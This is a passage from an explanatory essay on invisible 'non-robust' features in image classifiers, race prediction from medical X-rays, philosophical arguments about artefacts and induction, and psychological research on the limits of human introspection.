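| Average for cats | 5 | 0.1 |
| Average for dogs | −5 | −0.1 |
| Standard deviation within each class | 5 | 0.05 |
| Usefulness, after scaling | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness after the worst change of 0.2 | 0.68 | −0.89 |

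The texture is more useful than the ears because cats and dogs overlap less in it. But a change of 0.2 hardly affects the ears, while it gives a typical cat the texture of a typical dog. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a mathematical model of this kind, in which the most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its class average divided by its variance. The weights here are 0.2 for the ears and 40 for the texture. A typical cat scores 0.2 × 5 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, which is positive, so the classifier outputs "cat". Lowering the texture by 0.2 reduces the score to 1 − 4 = −3 and changes the output to "dog". Standard training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favour the ears for being visible.

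The definition of non-robust features depends on people only through the choice of permitted changes to an image. If a feature is positive for one image and negative for another, and a person can't tell the two apart, then she can't perceive the feature's value. She may still be able to predict it from something she can see, such as a cat, because ordinary photographs of cats nearly always have the cat texture. A mathematician could also describe the texture. Non-robust features are therefore mainly a problem for perception, and for predictions that must hold even when someone has altered the image.

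### Training on images that look mislabelled

To find out whether real photographs contain useful features of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment in five steps:

1. They trained a classifier in the standard way on photographs with correct labels.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a target class and changed the pixels slightly until the classifier assigned the photograph to that class.
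3. They stored the changed photograph with the target class as its label. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. They trained a new classifier on these images only.
5. They tested the new classifier on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In one version, they picked the target classes at random. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, under which, say, all dogs became cats and all cats became birds. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a restricted version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. The table shows how often each classifier was right about ordinary photographs:

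| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 or 11% accuracy. With random targets, what people can see in the images is almost useless for predicting the label. The small changes might add a trace of the target class's visible features, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement by Goh that found a little of this leakage. Leakage can't explain the result with the fixed rule, where what people can see is consistently paired with the wrong class. A classifier that learned from it would call dogs cats and get nearly every test photograph wrong.

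The small changes therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and correlate with the correct class there, and a network can learn these patterns even when visible features also fit the training labels. The experiment doesn't show how much an ordinary classifier relies on them. The 43.7% doesn't measure this, because the visible features were pushing the classifier toward wrong answers. Ilyas and colleagues also note that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit useful features.

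The researchers also rebuilt the training images to contain, as far as possible, only features that an adversarially trained network responds to. A classifier with standard training on these images resisted small changes much better than usual, so at least some of the vulnerability comes from the data. Shared non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Among five network designs, the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled those that had learned most from the fixed-rule images.

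Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. This is true of explanations that point to something a person can see, but it is too strong for descriptions. A report that a classifier relied on a certain fine texture in the fur could be accurate, and a reader could understand it without being able to see the texture, just as Ines understood the technician's account of her infrared box.

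### Race in X-ray images

Medicine provides a case in which nobody altered the images to fool a network. Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict the race that patients had reported for themselves, which the researchers treat as a social, political and legal category, not a biological one. They measured success with the AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random patient from a group than to a random patient outside it. A network that guessed would have an AUC of 0.5.

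For chest X-rays, the AUC was 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection used in training, and 0.91 to 0.98 on collections from other sources. It was 0.81 for mammograms and up to 0.96 for chest CT scans. The study compared the networks with a belief among radiologists, not with the scores of radiologists who had practised the task. In 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* did compare a foundation model for chest X-rays with board-certified radiologists. The model encoded significantly more demographic information, such as race, than the radiologists could read from the images.

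Gichoya and colleagues first tested whether the networks were inferring race indirectly, from traits such as body build or disease. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, breast density with 0.54, and the diagnoses with at most 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The networks also did about as well on patients with no abnormal findings as on all patients. But the AUC fell to 0.75 when the researchers trained a network on data with the same mix of diseases in every group. Balancing the data may have left fewer images to learn from, or disease may have mattered more than the other tests suggest.

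They then degraded the chest X-rays in many ways to find where the information was:

| Image | AUC for race |
| --- | --- |
| 160 × 160 pixels or more | above 0.95 |
| 4 × 4 pixels | still better than guessing |
| With added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Without the brightest areas, such as bone | 0.94 to 0.96 for Black patients |
| With the regions that heatmaps marked as important covered | at least 0.67 |
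| With any one square of a 3 × 3 grid removed | little change |
| With only one square of the grid kept | usually almost the same as for the whole image |

The researchers also trained networks on filtered images. A low-pass filter keeps broad variations in brightness and removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. The networks performed well on low-pass images until the images were severely degraded. They performed well on high-pass images even when the researchers and radiologists could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray. Neither the lungs nor the rest of the image was essential to the predictions, and the researchers could not isolate any feature responsible for them.

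A feature can be invisible to people without being fragile. The features Ilyas and colleagues describe can reverse under changes that nobody notices, whereas whatever predicts race in X-rays partly survives damage that makes the image unrecognizable. Gichoya and colleagues did not test changes designed to mislead the network, so the feature could still be non-robust in the strict sense. But it is probably not just noise, because it resists ordinary damage.

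Later researchers have found parts of an explanation. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the information lies in the shades of grey instead of the anatomy. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, summarize the result as showing that a network can identify race from the histogram alone. A histogram counts the pixels at each brightness but doesn't record their positions, so randomly rearranging the pixels of an x-ray would not change its histogram. This result would help explain why no single region was essential, but it leaves open why the shades differ between groups of patients.

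The networks may recognize race partly from how the X-rays were taken. Sutariya and Petersen report that *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) identified technical settings, such as the position from which the X-ray was taken, as major contributors. Gichoya and colleagues had considered this kind of explanation unlikely, partly because all the patients in two of their collections were imaged in the same places by the same procedures, presumably regardless of race. If the settings did vary with race, the networks may have been detecting differences in how hospitals treat patients.

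Studies of other medical data also suggest that models infer race indirectly. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a 2022 study of heart ultrasound videos, networks predicted age and sex accurately across institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate, generalized poorly to other institutions, and seemed to rely on medical differences already known to accompany race in large populations. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs* that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Models may therefore predict race from X-rays by combining clues about bodies, health and hospital procedure, rather than by detecting a single property.

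A diagnostic network may not rely on the bundle even if it could. Sutariya and Petersen trained networks to diagnose disease, froze them, and trained a small classifier to predict race from their activations. The classifier reached an AUC of only 0.64 on the same collection and 0.62 on another, far below the networks trained to predict race. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs lowered the score on the other collection to 0.59 and hardly affected diagnosis. Masking everything outside the lungs lowered it to 0.57 but made diagnosis less accurate. Neither step changed the score much on the original collection. The researchers had already excluded side views and used only one image per patient, so networks trained with less care might encode more information about race.

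A network can encode race without using it for diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues had concluded from earlier reports of unequal accuracy that medical models appear to use race. But according to Sutariya and Petersen's summary, Glocker and colleagues found that networks trained to diagnose disease encoded race about as much as a network trained on everyday photographs. They also found that the disparities in diagnosis tended to disappear after correcting for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

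### Signal, noise and artefact

If a network predicts race from the position of the X-ray machine, the regularity is genuine, but it isn't a fact about the patient's body. The philosopher Cameron Buckner has argued that the debate over invisible features needs a category for such cases. As Buckner (2020) puts it in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, researchers tended to assume that a feature must be either signal or noise, and an artefact is neither. It is a regularity that arises when an instrument or a way of processing data interacts with the world. His argument can be laid out in four premises and a conclusion:

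1. Some features that people can't see predict correctly in new data.
2. Correct prediction rules out noise, but it doesn't separate properties of the thing under study from artefacts.
3. An artefact can mislead anyone who doesn't know where it comes from.
4. People can't tell whether an invisible feature is an artefact by looking at it.
5. So before science relies on such features, researchers need a theory of the artefacts that neural networks produce.

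The mislabelled images support the first premise, and examples from outside machine learning support the second. Lens flare is a streak or ring of light that a bright source causes inside a camera. It predicts the source's position and strength, but the flare is not in the scene. Buckner's other example is a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He regularly got one when cycling through a particular forest in Germany, probably because sunlight flickered through the trees. During his time in Germany, the aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but nobody would call it a feature of the forest.

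A mathematical case shows how an artefact can be informative and misleading at once. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. For a signal that jumps between −1 and +1, the sum is

(4/π) × (sin x + sin 3x / 3 + sin 5x / 5 + …)

Near each jump, the sum of waves overshoots and reaches about 1.18 instead of 1. Adding more waves moves the peak closer to the jump but doesn't remove it. The overshoot, called the Gibbs phenomenon, reliably marks the jump's location but gives the wrong height. Buckner points out that it could help someone measure the rhythm of a heartbeat but cause serious errors for someone who needs the heartbeat's voltage to set a pacemaker.

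Once people know where an artefact comes from, they can remove it or use it. Researchers traced the faint checkerboard patterns in early generated images to the step size of one operation, and changed that operation to remove them. A passing train's horn seems to drop in pitch although its frequency is constant, and weather forecasters use the same effect to measure how fast a storm is approaching.

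Wallace's objection to the mislabelled-image experiment shows where Buckner's worry applies. The first classifier learned from correct labels and then determined both the changes to the images and their new labels, so the second may have picked up what the first had learned. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that the images could only have passed on non-robust features. The reply works, because the visible content of the images conflicted with their new labels. But one trained network selected all the patterns in the experiment, so the result doesn't settle whether they reflect properties of cats and dogs or arise from how such networks process photographs.

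The idea of an artefact is also less clear than the examples suggest. The migraine aura came from something real, the flickering light, and an artefact that predicts well must always have some such connection with the world. It would be wrong to describe the aura as part of the forest, but "light that flickers at a rate that affects this cyclist" would be true. Calling a predictive feature an artefact is therefore often a criticism of how it is described. Buckner himself accepts that what counts as an artefact depends partly on people's purposes. A film director may want lens flare, and colours themselves depend on how eyes and brains process light.

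Still, the argument holds without a sharp boundary, as long as ignorance of a feature's origin sometimes leads to false conclusions. In the X-ray case, for example, someone who took the networks' success as proof of a hidden anatomical difference between races could be badly wrong. Buckner's conclusion would be too strong only if it forbade all use of a feature until a complete theory exists. He doesn't go that far, because he sees drawbacks to discarding the features as well as danger in trusting them.

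### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

One might try to avoid the problem by preferring features that people find natural. Buckner connects this idea with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman invented the word "grue" for objects that are green before a certain time, say the end of 2100, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far was green, and because it was examined before the end of 2100, it was also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the first statement implies that emeralds will be green in 2101, and the second implies that they will be blue.

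Goodman argued that having a date in its definition does not make grue an artificial property. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue before *t* or green after it. Someone who grew up with both words would define "green" as "grue before *t* and bleen after it", so for her, green would be the property with a date in its definition. Goodman concluded that the only reason to prefer green is that it is entrenched, meaning that people have long used it to classify things and justify their conclusions, so the preference might be a historical accident.

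Quine argued that evolution shaped human perception to respond to properties that were useful for our ancestors to track, which is why green things look alike to us. This gives people some reason to trust the features that seem natural to them. By this standard, non-robust features are not natural, because they affect a network's output but not human judgement.

Suppose that two features correctly classify every lung X-ray in a hospital's archive. One responds to cloudy patches that a doctor can see, and the other responds to something nobody can see. The archive gives no reason to prefer either. Doctors will trust the cloudy patches, but if Goodman is right, their familiarity is only a habit. On Quine's account, familiarity deserves some weight in everyday surroundings but much less here, because human perception did not evolve for reading X-rays. Quine also expected mature sciences to gradually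 replace intuitive similarity with the features used in their best-confirmed theories. Buckner infers that a follower of Quine should welcome invisible features if they allow better prediction and control.

The riddle arises for green too, so it isn't a reason to doubt invisible features in particular. It shows that neither accuracy on past data nor a feature's strangeness can settle which feature will continue to hold. The X-ray case is easier to test than the emerald case, because nobody can examine an emerald from 2101 today, but researchers can collect X-rays from a hospital with different machines and see which of the two features fails.

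Some non-robust features do resemble grue. Goh described one kind, called containments, which mix a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. An example would be ear shape plus a large multiple of some faint speckle unrelated to cats or dogs. The ears make the mixture slightly predictive of the class, but a tiny change to the speckle reverses the prediction. Since ear shape alone always predicts better, Buckner suggests treating containments as unwanted artefacts. But Ilyas and colleagues point out that containments can't explain why classifiers trained on mislabelled images succeed. The small changes to those images would have altered only the speckle, and a classifier trained on speckle would not recognize ordinary cats.

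### Whether the features are real but alien

Buckner also considers the possibility that the features are real properties that only an "alien" kind of perception can detect. Most people have three types of colour receptor, while many birds have four. Two patches of plumage that look equally dull to a person can look very different to a bird, and the difference may determine which mate it chooses. People's inability to see this difference doesn't make it an artefact.

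The comparison is persuasive because people have independent evidence about birds. They can study the receptors, measure the light the feathers reflect, and watch how the birds behave. The mislabelled-image experiment provides no such evidence. Its features might be like the plumage, but they might also be familiar things in an unfamiliar form, or shortcuts that work only for one kind of training.

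Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, tested whether non-robust features correspond to things people recognise. They suggested that some of these features respond to small parts of visible patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and others to peculiarities of the dataset unrelated to anything visible. They trained classifiers on images that look mislabelled, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, then tested them on images rebuilt from the activations of an adversarially trained network, so that only robust features could help. Classifiers that had learned only hidden peculiarities should have had no success.

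The classifiers did learn some visible features. Those trained with random targets were right 21 to 23% of the time on rebuilt CIFAR-10 images, where guessing gives 10%, and 24 to 31% of the time on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives 11%. With the fixed rule, which makes visible features count against the classifier, the scores were 11 to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 22 to 24% on ImageNet. Some non-robust features must therefore be entangled with visible ones, as Springer and colleagues put it. The effect is small on CIFAR-10, and the experiment doesn't rule out that many other features are peculiarities of the data.

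"Alien" is the wrong word for entangled features. A feature that responds to the fine structure of a dog's nose may have an ordinary description even if the small changes that trigger it look like noise. People who see only those changes would conclude that the network relies on something incomprehensible, when it relies on a familiar object in a fragile way. People may even register some of these patterns without noticing. Buckner cites an experiment by Zhou and Firestone in which participants guessed the labels that networks give to adversarial images at rates above chance.

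Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, approached the matter from the other side. They reasoned that a real feature should be useful whatever method a network learns by. Following Ilyas and colleagues' procedure, they built one set of images that contained mainly robust features and another that contained mainly non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set by four methods. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three need no labels: the network learns to match altered versions of the same image, to fill in missing patches, or to remove noise. For each method, they then trained a simple classifier on the network's activations and calculated

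relative usefulness = accuracy with these features only / accuracy with ordinary images

A value of 1 means nothing is lost. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored at least 0.791 with all four methods, whereas non-robust features scored as low as 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection, non-robust features scored 0.645 when networks learned from labels and only 0.141 when they learned to remove noise. Similarly, adversarial examples often fooled networks of a different design that had learned by the same method, but seldom fooled networks that had learned by a different one. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a learning method and compare them with backdoors, meaningless marks that someone plants in training images to control a network's output.

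This is good evidence that the features are less general than visible ones, but weaker evidence that they aren't real. The non-robust images look like photographs of something unrelated to their label, with the useful pattern hidden in small details. Training a network to fill in missing patches strongly favors learning the unrelated object over the details. Its failure shows that this method misses the pattern, just as human eyes miss the plumage. The backdoor comparison also goes too far, because a planted mark predicts nothing in images where nobody has planted it, whereas Ilyas and colleagues' classifiers succeeded on untouched photographs.

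These studies suggest that networks learn a mixture of fragile detectors for ordinary things and regularities that they happen to use under one kind of training. They give little support to a simple version of the alien reading, in which networks have found a separate set of properties that any sufficiently good observer would find. Some of the learned features could still be real properties that humans can't perceive, but the experiments don't show how many.

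### What would count as evidence

If methods with different weaknesses all found the same invisible feature, that would be evidence that it is real. Buckner borrows this strategy, called triangulation, from sociology, where researchers study the same question with several methods because they fully trust none of them. Li and colleagues' comparison is an example, although a fairer comparison would use methods that could each be expected to detect fine detail. Agreement among networks that share a design or a training set is much weaker evidence. Buckner notes that researchers can't be sure they have varied the right design choices unless they know which choices produce which artefacts.

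The feature should also work across different instruments. If it predicts cats in photographs from one camera but not from another, it probably comes from the camera or its software. Testing on new data helps only if the new data were produced differently. Gichoya and colleagues' networks did well on X-rays from other hospitals, but those hospitals may position patients similarly, in which case the result would not be evidence of an anatomical feature.

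A measurement that doesn't involve a neural network would be even better. For example, a spectrometer can confirm a difference in plumage that people can't see. For the texture in the cat example, one could measure the structure of the fur under a microscope and check whether it varies with the feature's activation.

The most demanding test of whether a feature is real is to intervene on the object itself. Changing the pixels shows what the network responds to, but not whether the pattern has any role in the world. Buckner notes that medication might have prevented his migraine aura without changing anything in the forest. He also discusses protein folding, where networks may rely on complicated patterns spread along the whole chain of a protein. If biochemists could use such a pattern to produce a particular fold, that would be strong evidence that the pattern is not an artefact. He adds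 that this may be too much to require of every science, since some can only show that a pattern is stable across many situations.

For the X-rays, researchers could image the same volunteers several times, varying their position and the exposure settings. If the predicted race changed, the feature would depend partly on how the images were taken. If it stayed the same, researchers could look for a physical measurement, such as the density of some tissue, that accounts for the prediction. Gichoya and colleagues note that people differ more genetically within races than between them, so even this measurement would only correlate with the race patients report, not measure race itself.

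## What people can report about their own perception

Introspective access is the ability to report correctly, from the inside, what one's own perception relied on. Psychologists have compared people's reports about their own perception with the results of controlled experiments for decades, and the reports have often been wrong. A radiologist who can't see what a network uses to predict race may also be wrong about which patterns she herself uses to recognize pneumonia.

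### The reasons people give

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, took it as established that people are almost entirely unaware of how they perceive. They thought it would be absurd to ask someone how much she had relied on converging parallel lines to judge depth. They wanted to find out whether people know more about how they make judgements and choices, since people readily give reasons for those.

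In an experiment presented as a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson weren't sure why position had this effect. They suggested that shoppers may be in the habit of looking at everything before choosing, which favours whatever they see last.

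Position affected the group's choices, but that doesn't prove that everyone who denied being influenced by it was wrong. Suppose 40 out of 100 people choose the pair on the far right and 10 choose the pair on the far left. Without the effect, about 25 would choose each of the four pairs, so position may have decided only 15 of the 40 choices on the right. But anyone who said she had found a better pair was wrong, because no pair was better than the others.

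Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people infer the causes of their choices from general ideas about why people do things, rather than observing those causes. They are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. In another of the researchers' experiments, which supports this explanation, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students got a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no measurable difference to how moving they found the passage, yet 86% of those who had read the description said that it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect, so the readers' reports were apparently no better informed than an outsider's guess.

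The researchers acknowledged that they had deliberately looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about which factors would matter were no better than the participants' reports. They also acknowledged that people in the stocking experiment may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the experiments can't rule out accurate reports, for instance from people who were trained in introspection and were interrupted in the middle of a decision.

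### Replies that narrowed the claim

Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. Critics who reanalysed one of the follow-up studies found clear evidence that the participants did have some access. Ericsson and Simon defended verbal reports as data, especially thinking aloud during a task. Someone who thinks aloud reports what she is attending to at that moment, so she has less to reconstruct. Reports given after a task are less reliable, and later tests found a good deal of forgetting and fabrication in them. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats Ericsson and Simon's dispute with Nisbett and Wilson as typical of how polarized opinion about introspection had become.

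A recent reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), goes further. It argues that the position of the stockings was a cause of the decision process and not part of it, so introspection should never have been expected to reveal it. It adds that sceptics mistake reasoning and looking back for introspection. This may save introspection from the charge of error, but only by reducing what it is supposed to tell us. Anyone who wants to know which features she uses wants to know what in the input caused her response, and on this account she could never have learned that by introspection.

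The best evidence that people sometimes know how they make decisions comes from choices between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make such choices and then report how they had made them. The researchers used computational models to infer each person's method from the choices alone, and compared it with the report. The reports' accuracy varied widely across the five studies but was often high. Participants were more accurate than a sample of decision scientists had predicted, and more accurate than informed observers. If participants had only applied general ideas about what influences choices, they should have had no advantage over those observers.

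This result is a serious problem for Nisbett and Wilson's broadest claim. It is less relevant to perception, because someone choosing a flat can consciously compare the rent with the number of rooms, whereas nobody consciously compares the edges and shading that make a face look familiar.

### Reports of current experience

People's reports may be unreliable about their current experience as well as about causes. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2008) argues that people make large and lasting mistakes about what they are experiencing, even when they reflect on it patiently.

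One of Schwitzgebel's examples is the clarity of vision. Many people believe they see most of a scene sharply, with some blur towards the edges. They can check this by looking straight ahead while someone slowly moves a playing card in from the side. They usually can't identify the card until it is close to the point they are looking at. The sharp area is tiny, but the eyes move so often that people rarely notice. Schwitzgebel also points to persistent disagreement, for example about how detailed mental images are. Either people's experiences differ far more than their behaviour suggests, or some people are wrong about their own experiences.

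A defender of introspection can reply that the card measures what information people can extract, not what their experience is like. A scene might look detailed all over even if the person can't name the details. People also discover their mistake partly by introspecting more carefully, so the example may discredit hasty introspection more than introspection in general. Still, if people can go their whole lives without noticing how little they see clearly, they are unlikely to notice which small patterns their visual system relies on.

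### Skill without an account

Chick sexing is a well-known example of a skill that people have trouble explaining. Hatcheries want to separate female chicks from males on the first day, when the two look almost the same. A professional opens the chick's vent, glances at a tiny structure inside, and decides within seconds, with few errors. Trainees traditionally spent a long time practising beside an expert who corrected them. Philosophers often cite chick sexers as people who know the answer without knowing how they know it.

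Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to supply the missing account of how experts tell male chicks from female ones. With the help of a very experienced sexer, they identified where to look and a simple difference in shape. The structure tends to bulge in males and to be flat or hollow in females. They then tested novices on 18 photographs, which included rare and difficult cases. The novices first scored only slightly above chance, but after brief instructions about the location and the shape, they did about as well as a sample of experts. The photographs they found hard also became more like the ones experts found hard, with the correlation between the two groups' accuracy across photographs rising from 0.21 to 0.82.

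A skill can have a simple explanation even if experts can't give it. The rise in the correlation suggests that the experts were relying on the same difference in shape, though they could have been using something else that tends to go with it. The photographs also left out part of the job, since a professional has to hold a struggling chick and find the structure before judging it. The result is still encouraging for machine features, which may also have short descriptions even if the systems that use them can't provide any.

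### Perception that people deny having

People with blindsight can respond to things they deny seeing. The condition follows damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. In the 1970s, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues studied a patient, known as D.B., who said he saw nothing in a large part of his visual field. When they persuaded him to guess, he pointed to lights there and told horizontal lines from vertical ones far more accurately than he would have by chance. He was surprised to learn how well he had done.

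On the usual reading, D.B. perceived without experience, as Ines would with the implant that lets her know where the warm patch is but produces no sensation. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021) that blindsight patients instead have faint and unusual visual experiences, which they are reluctant to call seeing.

Caution could produce the same pattern. Suppose a flash raises the average of some signal in the patient's brain from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If he reports a flash only when the signal exceeds 3, he will report about 2% of flashes. But if he has to say which of two moments contained the flash, and picks the one with the stronger signal, he will be right 76% of the time. His sensitivity is the same in both tasks, and only his reluctance to say "yes" makes him seem blind in the first.

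Azzopardi and Cowey tested this in 1997 with another patient, G.Y., using a measure of sensitivity that corrects for such caution. He was more sensitive when he had to choose which of two moments contained something than when he had to say whether anything was there. People with normal vision looking at very faint patterns showed no such difference. This counts against the idea that blindsight is merely normal vision reported cautiously, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a patient whose standard for saying "yes" drifts from trial to trial would also appear less sensitive in the yes-or-no task.

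Anyone who relied on D.B.'s first reports would have badly underestimated what his visual system could do, whichever side of the dispute is right. On the usual reading, visual information guided his choices without his experiencing it, while on Phillips's reading, he had experiences that he denied or described badly.

### Finding a person's features without asking

Reverse correlation is a way to discover which features people use without relying on their reports. A researcher shows someone many images that vary at random, for example patches of visual noise, and asks her to say each time whether she sees a certain target. The researcher then calculates, for every point in the image,

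template = average brightness before "yes" − average brightness before "no"

Points that don't affect the answers average out to zero, and the rest form a picture of what the person was looking for.

For example, each image might have only two points, each randomly bright (+1) or dark (−1). If a person says "yes" only when the left point is bright, that point averages +1 in the "yes" images and −1 in the "no" images. Its template value is the difference, 2. The right point averages 0 in both groups, so its value is 0. Real people are less consistent. If the person's answers follow the left point only 60% of the time, its value drops to 0.4. After 100 trials, chance alone typically produces values of around 0.2, so the pattern would be hard to make out. After 10,000 trials, chance produces only about 0.02, and the pattern is clear.

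The method can also miss features that depend on how points relate to each other. If a person says "yes" whenever two points match, each point averages zero across the images that got a "yes" and across those that got a "no", so the template is empty. To find a feature like this, the researcher has to analyse combinations of points. The method also cannot reveal that someone relies on a property that never varied in the images.

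In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) asked fourteen people to judge how much computer-generated faces resembled four of their colleagues, whom they pictured from memory. In each of 1,800 trials, a participant saw six random faces, picked the one most like a given colleague, and rated the likeness from 1 to 6. A program had built each face from known measurements, so the researchers could work out which variations raised the ratings. The face's three-dimensional shape predicted the ratings, but its texture didn't.

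The researchers then predicted the same ratings from the activations of five neural networks. The networks that predicted them best also carried more of the information about face shape that people used. A simple statistical summary of the pixels did nearly as well as the best network, so good predictions didn't require a complex model. People also varied in what they relied on, and the models predicted a person's ratings better than other participants' ratings did.

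A participant in a reverse correlation study has to read the results to learn why a face reminds her of a colleague, just as she would to learn about a network.

### Responding to changes aimed at machines

If people use features they can't report, these might include some non-robust features, which are predictive patterns that can be reversed by changes too small to notice. Zhou and Firestone (2019) took an early step towards testing this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They showed people images that fool neural networks and, in most of their eight experiments, asked them to guess the machine's label. Many of the images were synthetic patterns, such as an orange-yellow blob that a network confidently classifies as a bagel. Others were altered photographs, digits or objects. Most of these images have patterns that are easy to see, so the experiments test whether people can anticipate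 a network's mistakes, not whether they respond to something they don't notice.

Zhou and Firestone reported that between 81 and 98% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. A year later, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated how often the participants had agreed with it on average:

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
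| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 48 labels, say what it is | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
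| Objects with an altered surface | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures give very different impressions of how much people agreed with the machine. In the tasks with 48 labels and 48 images, anyone who matched the machine on at least two images counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched it on one. By this rule, 45% of people guessing at random would agree with the machine. None of the 335 participants in these two tasks matched it on even half of the images. Agreement was above chance, but mostly because of a minority of images, some of which looked like the object the machine had named.

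Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from colour and rough shape, and ran five experiments to test this. One image contained a glowing orange curve, which the network labelled a volcano. If the other labels are random, a person can pick "volcano" because none of the others names something orange. The researchers therefore offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives. Over ten images, agreement with the network was 49.8% with random alternatives and 28.5% with similar-looking ones, where chance was 25%. The standardised effect size fell from 1.54 to 0.30.

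The choice of image mattered just as much. For the same ten labels, agreement was far above chance with the images that people found most typical of the label and below chance with the least typical ones, though the network was equally confident about both. Agreement was at chance with some images that fooled a network trained on handwritten digits, and with a new set of images that looked like television static. With images that fooled at least nine out of ten networks, agreement was slightly below chance when the alternatives were similar-looking.

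Zhou and Firestone had already doubted that people could ever see the gibbon in a famous, slightly altered photograph of a panda that a network takes for a gibbon. They suggested that human eyes may be too coarse to pick up such tiny changes, a limit that would reveal little about how people recognize objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail when someone changes an object's colour or pose, which people see perfectly well, so poor eyesight can't be the main difference between people and networks.

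Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, came closer to testing whether people respond to changes they don't notice. They limited how far any pixel could move from its original value. In their main experiments the limit was between 2 and 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, and people could look for as long as they liked. In one of these, 389 participants saw two versions of the same photograph, for instance of an omelette. One version was changed to make networks more likely to answer "cat", and the other to make them more likely to answer "truck". Participants had to say which version looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck.

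Across all sizes of change, people chose the version the networks favoured about 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. Their answers depended on the question, so they weren't just picking the cleaner image. Even when the size of the change was limited to 2, they chose the favoured version 52% of the time, a small but reliable effect (0.18 in standard units). A network the researchers hadn't used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. If both had responded to the changes on some trials and guessed on the rest, people would have responded on 4% of trials and the network on 71%.

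The study doesn't establish that the changes escaped notice. In a related experiment, the comparison image contained a mirrored version of the same change. People could tell that the image aimed at a class was more distorted, although the researchers found that this didn't explain people's choices. Some of the influence may also come from faint lines, which are an ordinary visual feature. Changes designed to fool vision transformers swayed people more than changes designed to fool an older type of network, and they followed the edges in the photograph more closely. People's preferences were weakly correlated with the strength of these edges (0.16).

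The findings are compatible with those of Dujmović and colleagues, who accept that such patterns may have small effects on people. Human perception seems slightly sensitive to some patterns that dominate a network's decisions. Few people would have predicted this from introspection, since hardly anyone would say that one omelette looks more like a cat than another.

### Whether people are just as opaque

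Critics often call networks black boxes. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, replies that this complaint rests on an inflated view of people, a bias he calls anthropofabulation. He argues that the explanations people give for their decisions serve mainly to justify those decisions, and that people often make them up without realizing it. Common sense instead treats these explanations as reports of what caused the decisions.

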